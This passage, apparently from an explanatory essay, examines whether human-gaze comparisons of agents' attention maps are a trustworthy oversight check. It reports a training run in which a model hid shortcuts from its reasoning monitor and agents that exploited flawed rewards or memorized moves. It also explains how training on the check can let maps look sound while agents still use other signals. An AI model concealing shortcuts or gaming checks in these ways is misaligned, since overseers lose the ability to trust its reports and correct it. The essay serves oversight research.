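For two image classifiers, the tuned maps resembled human attention more closely but were slightly less faithful to the model in most cases. For two models that detect vehicles and people in driving scenes, the tuned maps were generally both more human-like and more faithful. Maps of where people looked while searching for vehicles were often more faithful to these detectors than the existing saliency maps were, even though the people knew nothing about how the detectors worked. Finding a car may leave less choice about where to look than naming an object does.

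Even in the driving scenes, a supervisor can infer very little about a particular map's faithfulness from how human-like it looks. Across images, the correlation between a map's faithfulness and its resemblance to human attention was 0.09 for one detector and 0.18 for the other on the insertion test, and close to zero for both on the deletion test.

The comparison also depends on what people were doing when their attention was recorded. The classifiers' maps were closer to human attention when people were explaining a label than when they were only naming the object. Liu and colleagues suggest that people look at just enough to make a decision but look at more of the relevant evidence when they have to explain it. Gaze recorded from an expert at work is more like gaze during naming, so an agent may match it poorly because it uses valid evidence that the expert didn't need.

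People don't always find human-made attention maps easier to use than computed ones, either. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) asked people to classify images from only the parts selected by human gaze, human drawings or one of two saliency methods. Grad-CAM's selections worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but poorly for objects, while the other method's did the opposite. For some images, a saliency method's selections were as easy to interpret as the human ones.

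### When the check becomes a training target

Banayeeanzade and colleagues present explainability as an extra benefit of GABRIL, because people can understand the maps of agents trained with it. But GABRIL's loss trains a map of the agent's internal activity to match gaze, so a good match on the same kind of map after training is evidence that the loss worked, and much weaker evidence that the agent chooses actions for good reasons. The same applies to the increased overlap with gaze in gaze-trained robots and in the video models that Pani and Yang trained.

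Suppose half of a developer's agents are sound, meaning they depend on the right things. Human-like attention maps appear in 80 percent of the sound agents and 20 percent of the others. An agent with a human-like map then has an 80 percent chance of being sound.

Now suppose gaze training increases the share of sound agents to 70 percent, but gives human-like maps to 95 percent of the sound agents and 90 percent of the others. An agent with a human-like map now has a 71 percent chance of being sound, compared with 70 percent for an agent picked at random. Gaze training has improved the average agent but made the check almost useless. Agents that pass the check are also less likely to be sound than those that passed before.

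Selection can have a similar effect without any gaze loss. If a developer trains 20 agents and keeps the one with the most human-like map, showing a supervisor that map as further evidence would count the same evidence twice.

In October 2026, Google described a related problem with text in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

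The analogy with gaze is imperfect. The penalty directly discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts, whereas a gaze loss trains an agent to respond to the regions an expert looked at. GABRIL also acts on an internal layer that the agent uses to choose its actions, so changing the map can change what the agent relies on. Its higher scores in games with a printed number suggest that this happened to some extent. A model can more easily omit a sentence from its reasoning and still take the same shortcut.

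But an agent's map can mislead even if the agent conceals nothing. Training favours any solution that satisfies both losses. In one such solution, the map is bright on the ball, but the printed number still determines the move through a signal too weak to show up on the map. Nobody knows how often this happens in practice, and Google's figures can't be used to estimate it.

A gaze loss also usually targets only one kind of map, so a supervisor could check a GABRIL agent with a perturbation map. This would be more independent evidence than the map used in training, but not fully independent, because training on one map can affect the other.

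### Reviewing mismatches and testing behaviour

Supporters of comparing gaze can reply that a mismatch can help people decide what to review, since they can't watch everything an agent does, even if a match doesn't prove that the agent is sound. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents tracked the corridors of the maze but not the ghosts. This led them to check the game's rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero instead of a penalty. In Pong, a strong agent depended mainly on its own paddle and hardly at all on the approaching ball. The researchers took this as a sign that it had memorized a sequence of moves that beat one predictable opponent.

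Mismatches can still be useful after gaze training, but they are less informative. In the example where 70 percent of agents are sound, an agent whose map still looks wrong has a 46 percent chance of being unsound, compared with 30 percent for all agents. It makes sense to review those agents first. But nine-tenths of the unsound agents have human-like maps, so some of the review time should go to randomly chosen agents whose maps look fine.

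Reviewers also need to know how often mismatches are false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps often highlighted a tag even when the classifier didn't use it, and an agent can have a good reason to look somewhere an expert wouldn't. A useful trial would give reviewers a fixed amount of time and compare how many faults they found when clips were ranked by mismatch and when clips were chosen at random. If the trial included maps tuned to look human, as in Liu and colleagues' method, it would also show whether looking human helps reviewers find faults or just reassures them.

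Developers can check a gaze-trained agent more directly with behavioural tests that are not used in training. If they suspect that the agent relies on a printed number, they can change the number and see whether its move changes. For a robot, they can move the cup or add an unfamiliar object. A gaze loss can't make an agent pass these tests just by making its attention map more human-like.

Such tests cover only the changes that somebody thought to make, and developers can also tune a robot to pass them. If they keep adjusting the gaze loss until the robot succeeds with the moved cup, that test is no longer independent, and they will need new scenes to find out whether the robot has improved more generally.
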